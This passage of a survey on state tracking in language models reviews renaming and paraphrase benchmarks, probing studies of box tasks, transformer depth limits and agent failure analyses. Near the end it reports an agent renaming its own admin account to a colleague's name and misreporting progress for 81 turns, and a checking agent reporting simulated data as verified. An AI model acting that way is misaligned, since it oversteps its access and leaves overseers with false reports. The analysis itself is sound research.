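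The pattern is different for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 lost 41% of its solved tasks in the first group and 17% in the second, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 76% and 24%. The models may have learned standard methods for famous puzzles such as Blocksworld and fail to retrieve them when the names are gone. Or these puzzles may be harder, so any handicap lowers performance more. The published results do not show which domains these two models recognized.

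Random names also made Gemini 3.1 Pro think for longer, using substantially more tokens than on the ordinary tasks and sometimes reaching its token limit. The extra thinking probably made up for some of the missing meaning, and a higher limit might have reduced the drop in performance further.

A valid plan is strict but indirect evidence of state tracking. By the horizon formula, a model that completes 200-step plans half the time must get about 99.65% of its steps right. But it never has to report the state, and some tasks can be solved while tracking little of it. For example, GPT-5's longest valid plan has 1,729 steps and controls an elevator in the Miconic domain. A planner can solve such a task by serving one passenger at a time, which requires knowing little more than where the elevator is and who is still waiting. With random names, a model might also track the state perfectly and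 fail only because it miscopied a string.

### Misleading names

Some tests replace action names with misleading real words. In PlanBench's "Mystery" version of Blocksworld, picking up a block becomes "attack" and putting it down becomes "succumb". *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists twenty sets of names for the same actions. Some sets use nonsense strings such as "tltezi", and one uses near-opposites, with "release" for picking up and "grasp" for putting down. That set comes close to reversing the rules, since the model has to act against the usual meaning of the words.

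Misleading words can be harder for a model than meaningless ones. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes plans and repairs them after a program checks them. Qwen3-32B found Mystery, which uses misleading words, the hardest version of Blocksworld. The words made its reasoning longer, so it needed a larger token budget to do well. The larger gpt-oss-120b did well with a smaller budget. This fits the 2023 result that ChatGPT followed reversed rules better when random strings replaced the English words OPENED and OBTAINED.

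### Renaming a quarter of the names at a time

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from 2024 without a thinking mode, on 40 Blocksworld tasks. They replaced a growing share of the action and relation names with meaningless strings but kept the starting positions, goals and shortest solutions the same.

| Names replaced | Valid plans (of 40) | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
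| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 27 | 67.5% | 52–80% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% | 47–76% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% | 33–63% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% | 24–53% |
| 100% | 16 | 40.0% | 26–55% |

Forty tasks are too few to show whether the decline is steady, but the overall drop of 27.5 points is about 2.6 standard errors. The model always attempted a plan, so refusals did not contribute to the drop.

Debnath and colleagues attribute the entire drop to how easily the model can interpret the names, which were the only part of the tasks that changed. The drop does not show that the model lost track of the blocks, because a plan failed if any line was not a properly written action or used an old name such as "stack" instead of the new one. The added failures were a mixture of malformed actions and actions that were impossible in the current state, and only the impossible actions suggest a tracking error.

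Their paper is also much more pessimistic about planning in general than Corrêa and colleagues' paper. It opens by saying that language models perform poorly on classical planning and cites studies from 2023, including one for the claim that frontier models solve fewer than 3% of standard problems. Its own experiment used a two-year-old model that could write at most 2,048 tokens and was told to return only the final list of actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro could use 32 times as many tokens.

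The tasks were far easier than Corrêa and colleagues'. They had at most eight blocks and could be solved in at most ten steps, whereas Corrêa and colleagues' largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks. Qwen 2.5 72B also solved almost none of Debnath and colleagues' delivery tasks, even with ordinary names. The experiment is good evidence that names affect the performance of an older model that answers without much reasoning, but it provides little evidence of what the best models of 2026 can do.

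### Small edits to a conversation

Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, in *PRAGWORLD*, a benchmark presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, changed the facts of a problem instead of its names. They started from conversations between two people about, for example, who left which fruit in which room. After each conversation came a question with the answer "yes" or "no". They then made seven kinds of small edit:

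| Edit | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | He didn't leave oranges in the garage. | He did. |
| Substitution | B left watermelons there. | B left oranges there. |
| Swap | A asks about oranges, and B mentions watermelons. | A asks about watermelons, and B mentions oranges. |
| Quantity | There are two strawberries. | There are three. |
| Quantifier | All the grapefruits are in the playroom. | Some of them are. |
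| Connective | Jack brought apples and oranges. | Jack brought apples or oranges. |
| Odd fact | The cake has fifty candles. | The cake changes color when someone claps. |

The researchers tested ten models, all small or old by the standards of 2026. Nine were open models with 0.5 to 16 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-3.5. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of five of the models on the hand-edited conversations. In the last column, a model scores only if it answers correctly about a conversation and all its edited versions.

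| Model | Original | Edits that change the answer | Edits that keep the answer | Original and all edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 79 | 74 | 74 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 75 | 70 | 49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71 | 72 | 69 | 43 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68 | 73 | 67 | 38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49 | 55 | 45 | 14 |

The edits themselves barely affected accuracy. GPT-3.5 was correct on 71% of the original conversations and 71% of the edited ones. The scores in the last column are low mainly because a model had to get every answer in a group right, though Vashistha and colleagues take them as a sign that the models' picture of the conversation is brittle. The scores imply 98 originals and 402 edited versions, or about five questions per group. If GPT-3.5's errors were independent, it would get all five right only about 18% of the time (0.71 to the fifth power). It got all five right 43% of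 the time, so its errors were concentrated in certain conversations.

Many of the errors also seem to reflect a bias toward answering "no". GPT-3.5 was right on 94% of the questions when the correct answer was "no", but on only 53% when it was "yes". In a separate test of 364 questions about what the speakers had said so far, it got 86% right, which suggests that it usually had the information it needed.

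Some of the official answers are also debatable because they assume that "some" means "not all" and that "or" means "one but not both". People often use the words this way, but in formal logic "some" can include "all" and "or" can include "both".

### Harmful layers

Vashistha and colleagues also looked for the source of the errors inside the models. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, each containing a processing block called an MLP. The researchers switched off one layer's MLP at a time and measured accuracy again. They labeled the layer useful if accuracy fell and harmful if it rose.

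In Phi-3.5-mini, Vashistha and colleagues identified layers 2, 9 and 16 as useful and seven others as harmful. The harmful layers had the most effect on edits that changed "and" to "or" and the least on swaps. They suggest that these layers carry misleading signals or shortcuts. They then tried one kind of training that penalizes strong output from harmful layers and another that strengthens useful layers. After the second kind of training, switching off any layer in Qwen 2.5 7B lowered its accuracy.

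"Harmful" here only means that the model scored higher on this benchmark without the layer. Since several of the models lean toward one answer, switching off a layer could raise the score just by making the model output "yes" more often. Ordinary training on similar examples also raised scores on complete groups, from 49% to 59% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 22% to 48% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

### Agents that know the synonym but leave the object

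An agent can understand a reworded request and still fail to act on it. Kim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, tested this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They turned 226 instructions into 6,554 reworded ones, changing "Put a book in sidetable" to "put a novel in the end table", for example.

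Every model did worse on the reworded instructions, with relative losses between 21% and 52%. The models had at most 24 billion parameters. Some of the small ones had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, on instructions built from a few fixed templates. One of these, with 7 billion parameters, fell from 96% success to 62%, and its lead over an ordinary model twice its size shrank from 14 points to less than two.

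New verbs and added words (as in "hardcover book") did little harm. Synonyms for objects hurt performance the most, and the trained 7-billion-parameter models usually succeeded less than 20% of the time when instructions used them. Yet when Kim and colleagues gave these models the full list of object names and asked which one a synonym referred to, the models answered correctly almost 80% of the time. After finding the object, the trained agents took it in over 90% of cases when the instruction used its original name, but in only 20% to 56% when it used a synonym.

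The agents have some reason to hesitate, because an agent looking for a "novel" that finds a "book" can't tell whether a closer match is in a drawer it hasn't opened. Kim and colleagues wrote a small program that compares the synonym with the objects seen so far, estimates whether a better match is likely to turn up, and then replaces the word in the instruction. With this program, the 7-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose from 62% to 77%. Much of the trouble was therefore in connecting the word to the object, since the agent could do the task once it had the right name.

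Indirect requests, such as "is the book in the sidetable yet?" and the remark that the side table was missing a book, also lowered success. They are paraphrases only in a loose sense, since a model that took the question literally would just answer it.

### Larger agents with reworded tasks

Rewording affects the strongest agents less, but it still affects most of them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on GAIA, which requires research with a web browser and files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. They had GPT-4o write five reworded versions of each task, then divided accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals and capped the ratio at 1.

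Robustness scores published on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* range from 0.76 to 0.96. The three most accurate agents, which solve 79% or 80% of the tasks, score between 0.85 and 0.90, while the most robust agent, at 0.96, solves only half of them. Most agents handled simulated tool failures and changed data formats well, so Rabanser and colleagues single out rewording as a weakness that still separates models. They found modest improvement in the newest models.

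On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 0.87 and GPT-5.5 scored 1.00, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.95 across the airline tasks and GAIA, which implies a GAIA score of about 0.90.

These scores are rough. There are only 26 airline tasks, and GPT-5.2's score corresponds to losing about two of them. Capping the ratio at 1 also lowers the average score, because chance gains can't offset chance losses. However, a ratio of two averages can overstate robustness, because tasks that switch from failure to success offset those that switch the other way. Some of GPT-5.5's task results may therefore have changed despite its perfect score.

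New wording can cause errors in the software around a model even when the model itself handles it well. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a Qwen3-235B agent with an external program that lists completed steps and blocks repeated ones. With familiar phrasings, this program raised success from about 30% to about 97%. When another model rewrote the requests, the setups that relied on text alone did as well as before, but those with the blocking program got worse. The program misinterpreted some requests and reported that a step was already done, so the agent skipped it.

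### Robots that ignore the instruction

Models that control robots or predict physical outcomes usually produce movements or predicted images instead of text, and they often learn from far less varied language than chat models do. *LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model that reads an action in words, such as a command to move the gripper, and predicts what the camera will show next. A planning program tries out many actions this way and picks those whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

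When the model was trained only on robot and simulation data, which described actions in fixed templates, rewording the actions lowered its average planning score from 59.3 to 52.5. When the training data also included captioned videos and image-editing instructions, rewording lowered the score only from 61.6 to 61.0. The more varied language in training apparently removed almost all of the model's sensitivity to rewording.

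A robot can also appear robust to rewording because it ignores its instructions. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models that turn camera images and instructions into robot arm movements. Rewording the instructions lowered success rates by an average of 25 points, less than most of the other changes they tried, such as moving the camera. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell by only 16 points.

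OpenVLA-OFT's success rate hardly changed on one group of tasks when it was given no instruction at all. When asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, it almost always failed, because the robot still tended to reach for the original object. It had learned what to do in each scene and made little use of the words. A blank instruction is a useful control for any test of rewording, because if a model does equally well without the instruction, its success doesn't show whether it understood the wording.

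More recent robot models still vary widely in how well they follow reworded instructions. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), success rates ranged from 51% to 82%, and the models most robust to visual changes were not always the most robust to rewording.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity to wording found in earlier studies arises because correct answers are marked wrong when they come in an unexpected form. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 differently worded templates. The usual way to score the multiple-choice tests is to compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options, without using a written answer. Hua and colleagues compared this with having another language model read the written answer and judge whether it was correct.

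On a set of science questions, Gemma 2 9B's scores ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual scoring method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a language model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues report a range of 17 points here, which is impossible with such a small standard deviation across 12 templates, but 1.7 points would fit.) On mathematics problems, where the usual scoring program already recognized equivalent answers, scores varied little across templates under either method.

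*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) supports part of this argument with its finding that the gap between English and Spanish scores on multiple-choice tests shrank when scoring considered several phrasings of each option instead of one.

Average accuracy can stay stable while the answers to individual questions change with the template. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the answer was either right in all 12 templates or wrong in all 12, and the other 27% had mixed results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, 48% had mixed results. The models always chose the most likely next word, so random word choice does not explain this.

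When a language model acts as judge, the wording of its instructions can also affect the results. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the judges' instructions and found that this could change which model came out best. The effect was strongest for factual questions and absent for a standard dialogue test. Hua and colleagues did get nearly the same results from two different judges, but only on one benchmark.

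The objection applies to some tests of planning and acting more than others. It is strongest for Debnath and colleagues' experiment, where one badly formatted line was enough to fail a plan. It hardly applies to Kim and colleagues' agents, because an agent that doesn't move the book has failed even under lenient scoring. Rabanser and colleagues checked the effect of faulty grading directly by removing the 24 of the original 50 airline tasks that contained errors. This raised the agents' accuracy but did not reliably make them more robust.

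## What models do internally when the state changes

A model that correctly lists the contents of Box 1 could have worked them out in two ways. It might update a record of every box as it reads each operation, or it might wait until the question arrives and then look back for information about Box 1. Both methods can give the same answers on an ordinary test, but they fail in different situations, so researchers have looked inside models to see which one they use.

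### Probes and interventions

A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list in every layer. These numbers are the model's internal activity. A token's list can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so if the question comes last, what the model computes while processing the operations can't depend on which box the question is about.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train, without changing the language model, to read a fact from these numbers, such as whether the key is in Box 2. An *intervention* alters the numbers during a run to see whether the answer changes. Researchers may replace them with numbers from a run on a different text, or erase only the part that a probe reads. Vashistha and colleagues used a cruder intervention in PRAGWORLD, switching off whole layers.

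*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) explains why both probing and intervention are needed. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it. If changing that information inside the model changes its answer, the model does use it. A failed probe is harder to interpret, because the information may be stored at another word or in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

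### No running record of seven boxes

Tang and colleagues used both methods on the box task. Each text ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the", and they probed the model's activity at the final "the". They worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B, an open model trained on code, and repeated parts of the study on Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 2B.

| Probe | What it had to identify | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Chance |
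| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All boxes | Which of the seven boxes holds the object, if any | Below 30% | About 12% |
| Queried box | Whether the object is in the box the question is about | Nearly 90% | About 50% |

Probes for the contents of every box did poorly on CodeLlama-13B, but probes for whether the text had mentioned an object did well. This suggests that the model represented which objects had been mentioned but not which box each one was in. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern.

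The 90% accuracy is only slightly better than always answering "no", which would be right about six times out of seven because most of the mentioned objects are in other boxes. The queried-box probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed in the box were actually there. When Tang and colleagues applied similar probes to the box numbers in the operations, these figures fell to 29% and 13%. CodeLlama-13B apparently gathered the contents of Box 1 only after the question named it. The comparison isn't quite even, because the probes on the operations read only the model's last layer, and earlier layers might have held more information.

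Once the model reaches "the", it seems to combine the operations in parallel rather than replay them in order. If it replayed them, early layers would hold the box's earlier contents and later layers its final contents. Tang and colleagues tested for this pattern on questions the models had answered correctly. The earlier contents were no easier to read in early layers, and they showed up in about the same layers as the final contents.

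CodeLlama-13B tracks boxes poorly, however, and a more reliable model might work differently. In this format, CodeLlama-13B named the exact contents of a non-empty box at most 29% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B did so 26% to 56% of the time, depending on the number of operations, and 57% to 91% of the time when the prompt included two worked examples.

### How the model puts and removes objects

Transformers move information between tokens through components called attention heads. By swapping the output of individual heads between runs, Tang and colleagues traced how CodeLlama-13B gets from "Put the watch into Box 1" to the answer "watch":

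1. At the "1" in the *put* sentence, one group of heads reads the sentence and notes the watch's place in the order of objects.
2. At the "1" in the question, another group finds the earlier "1" and picks up that place.
3. At the final "the", a further group collects the place from the question's "1".
4. In later layers, the last group goes to that place in the text and makes "watch" a more likely next word.

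The model handles objects in the opening description much as it handles objects added by a *put*. It uses partly different heads for the two, but they pass on the same kind of signal. In effect, the model treats a *put* as one more line of the description. This works for one object at a time, but CodeLlama-13B seldom combined objects from the description with those from a *put*. After a single *put*, it usually named only the new objects or only the original ones, and its full answer was correct only about 19% of the time.

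Removal is harder to study because its only visible result is a word missing from the answer. Tang and colleagues therefore compared how likely a model was to name an object with and without a *remove* sentence. When the apple was in Box 1 and the question was about Box 0, adding "Remove the apple from Box 1" lowered the ranking of "apple" relative to the other objects, even though the apple was never a correct answer. The effect was stronger when the sentence removed the apple from the box the question was about, so it depended partly on the box. Most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models they tested showed the same pattern, including some with no special training on code.

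The researchers then looked for the signal behind this effect. Probes could detect that an object had been removed both at the object's name and at the box number, and somewhat better at the box number. Erasing the signal at the box number had no effect, but when the researchers erased it at the object's name, in an early layer, the model named the removed object again. CodeLlama-13B seems to attach a "removed" tag to the word "jar" and then avoid that word, whichever box the jar was in. A *move* combines this tag with a *put*.

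This shortcut does no harm in the standard box task, where no two boxes hold objects with the same name. An object removed from its box is no longer in any box unless the operation puts it in another one, so the model doesn't need to track which box it came from.

### Three failures that the shortcut predicts

If the tag ignores the box, a model should fail when the box matters. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three such cases:

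| Start | Operations | Question about | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The pill is in Box 0 and the hat in Box 3. | Remove the hat from Box 0. | Box 3 | The hat |
| One pill is in Box 0. A jar and another pill are in Box 3. | Remove the pill from Box 0. | Box 3 | The jar and the pill |
| The apple is in Box 0 and the peach in Box 1. | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach into Box 0. | Box 0 | The apple and the peach |

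A text counted as a failure when the model left out the object that the tag would suppress. Erasing the tag in those cases tested whether the object came back. All figures are percentages, and the repair rates are for whichever layer worked best.

| Case | CodeLlama-13B failed | Repaired | Llama 3.1 70B failed | Repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removal from the wrong box | 84 | 66 | 49 | 59 |
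| Same name in two boxes | 56 | 73 | 27 | 74 |
| Object removed and put back | 62 | 24 | 1 | 50 |

Some of CodeLlama-13B's failures may be ordinary omissions, since it also left out about a third of the correct objects after a single *put*. But erasing the tag brought the object back in most of the failed texts about wrong boxes and shared names. This is good evidence that the tag caused many of these failures. If erasing it caused no new failures, CodeLlama-13B's failure rate would fall from 84% to about 29% for the wrong box and from 56% to about 15% for shared names.

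The wrong-box case is the least fair of the three because the texts give no rule for removing an object from a box it isn't in. Someone who asks for the hat to be removed from Box 0 when it is in Box 3 has probably misspoken, and a helpful listener might remove it from Box 3. The case with two pills isn't ambiguous in this way, and even the larger model failed it in more than a quarter of the texts.

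For the returned peach, the prediction held only for the smaller model. Llama 3.1 70B failed in 1% of the texts, perhaps because it relied on the *put* sentence, where "peach" appears again without a tag. Its repair rate is therefore based on at most four texts. CodeLlama-13B failed often, and erasing the tag seldom helped. Tang and colleagues point out that this case also requires a model to put the removal and the return in the right order, which erasing a tag cannot do.

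These models date from 2023 and 2024, and they had to answer without any written reasoning. Researchers need open models for this work because they cannot inspect the internal activity of closed ones. A thinking model could write "Box 3 still holds a pill" before it answers, and Tang and colleagues did not test whether such a model fails on the same texts. The two worked examples seemed to change how CodeLlama-13B handled removals, so the shortcut may depend on the prompt as well as the model.

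### Models that do represent a state

Other studies have found something closer to a continuously updated representation of the state. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to continue written records of Othello games. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), it builds an internal representation of the board and updates it as the game goes on, and larger models trained on the game develop very similar representations. This evidence warrants some caution because the probing method produces a faint, jumbled board pattern even from random transformations of the moves.

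Li, Guo and Andreas trained small models to follow a row of three or five objects through up to 100 shuffles. The models had to give the order of the objects after every shuffle, and they learned to do so almost perfectly. They combined shuffles in pairs rather than applying them one at a time. With four shuffles, a model would combine the first with the second and the third with the fourth, then combine the two results. Each round doubles the number of shuffles covered, so 100 shuffles take seven rounds. The probe results fit this method, because the longest sequence for which the probes could read the correct order roughly doubled from layer to layer.

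Some models first computed whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, a shortcut that rules out half of the possible orders, and then combined shuffles to find the exact order. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. Models without the shortcut were generally more accurate on longer sequences, but accuracy fell steeply in both groups at some point past the training length.

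These models had to track the state at every step because they were trained to report it. In the box task, a model doesn't need to work out what is in Box 4 until somebody asks about it. Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference may also arise because the box operations name the objects they affect, so a model can look them up later. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language.

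In *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (NeurIPS 2024), Li, Cao and Cheung argue that a model keeps the parts of the state that its task requires. They gave models a planning task in which an agent moves objects between containers, for example taking a beer from one basket to a crate and removing the letter from another basket. Predicting the effect of an arbitrary action would require a full description of this world, including the place of every object. To choose its next move, the agent only needs to know which object to handle next and in which direction it lies.

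Llama 2 13B completed 3% of the tasks in the simpler of two versions without extra training, and 88% after training on the task. Training made the facts that matter for the next move much easier for probes to read at the point where the model chose its action, but hardly changed how well they could read the full layout there. Probes could still read the objects' locations almost perfectly at the words that named the objects, so the information was spread across the text and the model gathered only what it needed for its next move.

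Li, Cao and Cheung use this to explain why earlier studies disagreed. A model needs nearly the whole board to predict legal moves in Othello, so finding the board with a probe does not show that the model would track world state in general. Tang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the contents of the queried box were readable just where the model needed them, while the contents of the other boxes were not.

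### The limit on depth

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long its input is. Within a layer it can process all tokens at once, but a calculation in which each step needs the previous result has to pass through several layers. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) explain in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that this limits state tracking. Suppose a model reads a long series of swaps among five balls, such as "swap ball 1 and 3", and has to say where ball 5 ends up. A transformer that answers directly almost certainly cannot do this for sequences of every length, regardless of its training.

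The class TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve for inputs of any length. Transformers that answer directly can solve only problems in TC⁰. Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that includes TC⁰ and lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length. If such a fixed-depth circuit could track five objects, the two classes would be the same. Most theorists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it. Tracking a chess game is equally hard if each move is given only as a starting and a target square.

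Merrill and colleagues found the same limit in common state-space models, an alternative to transformers, even though these models carry a state from token to token. A simple recurrent network, an older design that recomputes its entire state at each token, can do the task with one layer.

The limit applies to sequences of unlimited length and to five or more objects. Combining shuffles in pairs doubles the number of shuffles covered with each round, so a few extra layers let a model track much longer sequences. Li, Guo and Andreas note that a fixed number of layers is enough for three objects, so the limit doesn't explain why Rezaee and colleagues found GPT-3.5 close to guessing after two swaps among three people.

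*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state tracking into four levels according to how a step changes a variable. The last column shows how Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did on long sequences.

| How a step changes a variable | Example | Results of the four models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sets it once and for all | x = 4, never changed | Strong |
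| Replaces it with a stated value | x = 4, later x = 2 | Strong |
| Changes it relative to its old value | x = x + 5, starting again from zero past a maximum | Down to chance at 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |
| Gives it another variable's value | x and y trade values | Down to chance at 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |

The box task belongs to the second level because an operation like "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" gives the apple's destination, so only the last operation on the apple matters. The depth limit applies to the fourth level, so it cannot explain why CodeLlama-13B loses track of the second pill. The warehouse logs that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 failed on belong to the fourth level, because their operations rotate items among slots.

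Trained models can fail on problems well within their theoretical limits. In the same study, small transformers trained from scratch on sequences of up to 256 steps learned the two easiest levels at those lengths but made errors on longer sequences. They never fully learned swaps, even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, handled the three easiest levels perfectly at up to 64,000 steps. Among ready-made models, Olmo 3 7B got about 90% of second-level problems right at best and was at chance on swaps.

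### Writing the state down

Written reasoning eases the depth limit because the model runs through all its layers again for each token it writes, and can read what it has already written. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much text is needed for an input of length n:

| Reasoning steps | What a transformer can then solve |
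| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | Slightly more at most |
| In proportion to n | Any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do |
| In proportion to a power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The boxes and keys have a fixed number of possible states, as do the five balls. In theory, a model that writes a constant amount per operation can therefore track either through any number of operations. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no bound on its reasoning can carry out any computation.

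In practice, the amount of text a model can write matters. The warehouse logs had 2,048 operations and Claude Opus 4.8 could write 128,000 tokens, which leaves about 62 tokens per operation, or fewer than four for each of the sixteen slots. That is hardly enough to write out the whole warehouse after each operation, but it is ample for following a single item, as Opus did in all the answers it completed. The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. All four models that fell to chance on long sequences of swaps were reasoning models.

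Tang and colleagues offer another reason why written steps help, though they did not test it directly. In CodeLlama-13B, the signal at the box number, which records where an object was removed from, weakened as more operations followed, while the tag on the object's name stayed steady. Splitting a long story into short steps would let a model use the more accurate box-number signal before it weakens.

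There is little evidence about what happens inside a model that reasons before it answers. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, as it moved through a grid toward a goal. Before the model reasoned, they could recover a rough map from its activity, including its own position and the goal's, using probes more flexible than the linear ones used on the box task. After it reasoned, the map was less distinct and the next move was easier to decode, much as Li, Cao and Cheung would predict. But the prompt showed the whole current grid at every step, so the model never had to remember a change. Arghal and colleagues chose this design partly because agents built on language models, including frontier models, did poorly when part of the grid was hidden, often returning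 to places they had already visited.

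## State errors in working agents

An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user settings and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching the directory for Alex. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

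*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) reconstructs this run from its published log. Of the agent's 98 actions, only the renaming and the message changed anything in the company. The agent twice saw evidence of the mistake but never responded to it. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) introduced the simulated company to test agents on office work, and the best agent in that study completed 30% of the tasks. One early run cannot show how common such failures are, but it contains several kinds of error that are easy to confuse.

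### What changes when a model acts

An agent that has lost track of a key can open the box and look, which most of the models in the box tests could not do. Such feedback can help a great deal. In the kitchen simulation SIMMER, seeing the result of each action almost eliminated GPT-5.4's impossible steps.

But an agent's mistakes also change the world it observes next. After the renaming, there really was an account called Alex Turner in the company chat, and it belonged to the agent. Some changes are permanent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, points out that an agent often cannot undo a payment or a sent message because it doesn't control the system involved. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back an agent's changes.

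The horizon formula leaves out the possibility of correcting a mistake. Wang and colleagues add it in a simple model with made-up rates. At each step, an agent that is on track has a 3% chance of making an error, and one that is off track has a 5% chance of failing for good and some chance of recovering. If agents never recover, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. With a 25% chance of recovery per step, about 60% do, even though the error rate is the same.

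An agent can go wrong at several points between seeing the world and changing it:

| Error | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Misreading an observation | The agent looks into Box 2, which holds the silver key, and notes that the box is empty. |
| Failing to update | The agent takes the silver key, then goes back to Box 2 to fetch it. |
| Acting wrongly on a correct belief | The agent writes that the silver key is in Box 2, then opens Box 1 to get it. |

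Misreading and failing to update are *belief errors*, because the agent is wrong about the state of the world. Acting wrongly on a correct belief is an *action error*. More frequent checks can correct a false belief, but they do little for an agent whose beliefs are already correct. The run with the renamed account contained both kinds of error. Renaming the account was an action error, and the agent waited a long time because it falsely believed that Alex had received the question.

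An action that silently fails is a good test of whether an agent updates its view of the world state. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) gives an agent two points for recognizing that its last action had no effect and adapting, one point for adapting without mentioning the failure, and none for continuing as if the action had worked. Agents notice failures more often when a tool reports them. Wang and colleagues cite Obada Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in 59%.

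### Unused evidence in 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that require web research. For each run, they recorded the earliest error that led to the failure and followed it until the wrong result appeared. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the wrong result was 67% of the run.

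In most runs, something had contradicted the error before the failure:

| What happened | Runs |
| --- | --- |
| The run contained evidence against the error | 68 of 95 (72%) |
| An agent received the evidence, but none mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on | 19 |
| An agent acted on the evidence | 7 |

Agents therefore ignored the evidence or failed to act on it in 60 of the 68 runs (88%). In one case, an agent responsible for checking noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

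Forty-two percent of the failures began with a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information, 26% with an invented fact or result, and 11% with a misread or dropped observation. Misreadings took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, compared with five for inventions, but there were only ten misreadings.

An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34 runs, usually by replanning or trying again, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agents soon returned to the same loop. Restoring an agent's own earlier state would have been enough to fix the error in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the flaw was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agents would have repeated the error after being restored.

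The sample includes only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents overlook evidence in general. Runs in which an agent notices and repairs a mistake are more likely to succeed and therefore be left out. Even if agents used contrary evidence nine times out of ten, they could have ignored it in almost all of the failed runs. The failed runs still contain some repairs. In 11 of these runs, Wang and colleagues placed the fatal error later than human annotators had, usually because the agent had already corrected the mistake the humans marked.

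Anthropic's Claude, a language model, did all the annotation. No human repeated it, but existing human labels of the decisive mistake provide a partial check. The step Claude marked as the start of the error was within one step of the human label in 59% of the 88 runs. Claude read each run to the end before judging it, and evidence that looks decisive after a failure may have been hard to pick out at the time.

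The collections date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about newer agents. In 16 runs, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had given. None of the runs had lasting effects on outside systems, so the study could not examine errors that agents cannot undo.

### Losing track of a long analysis

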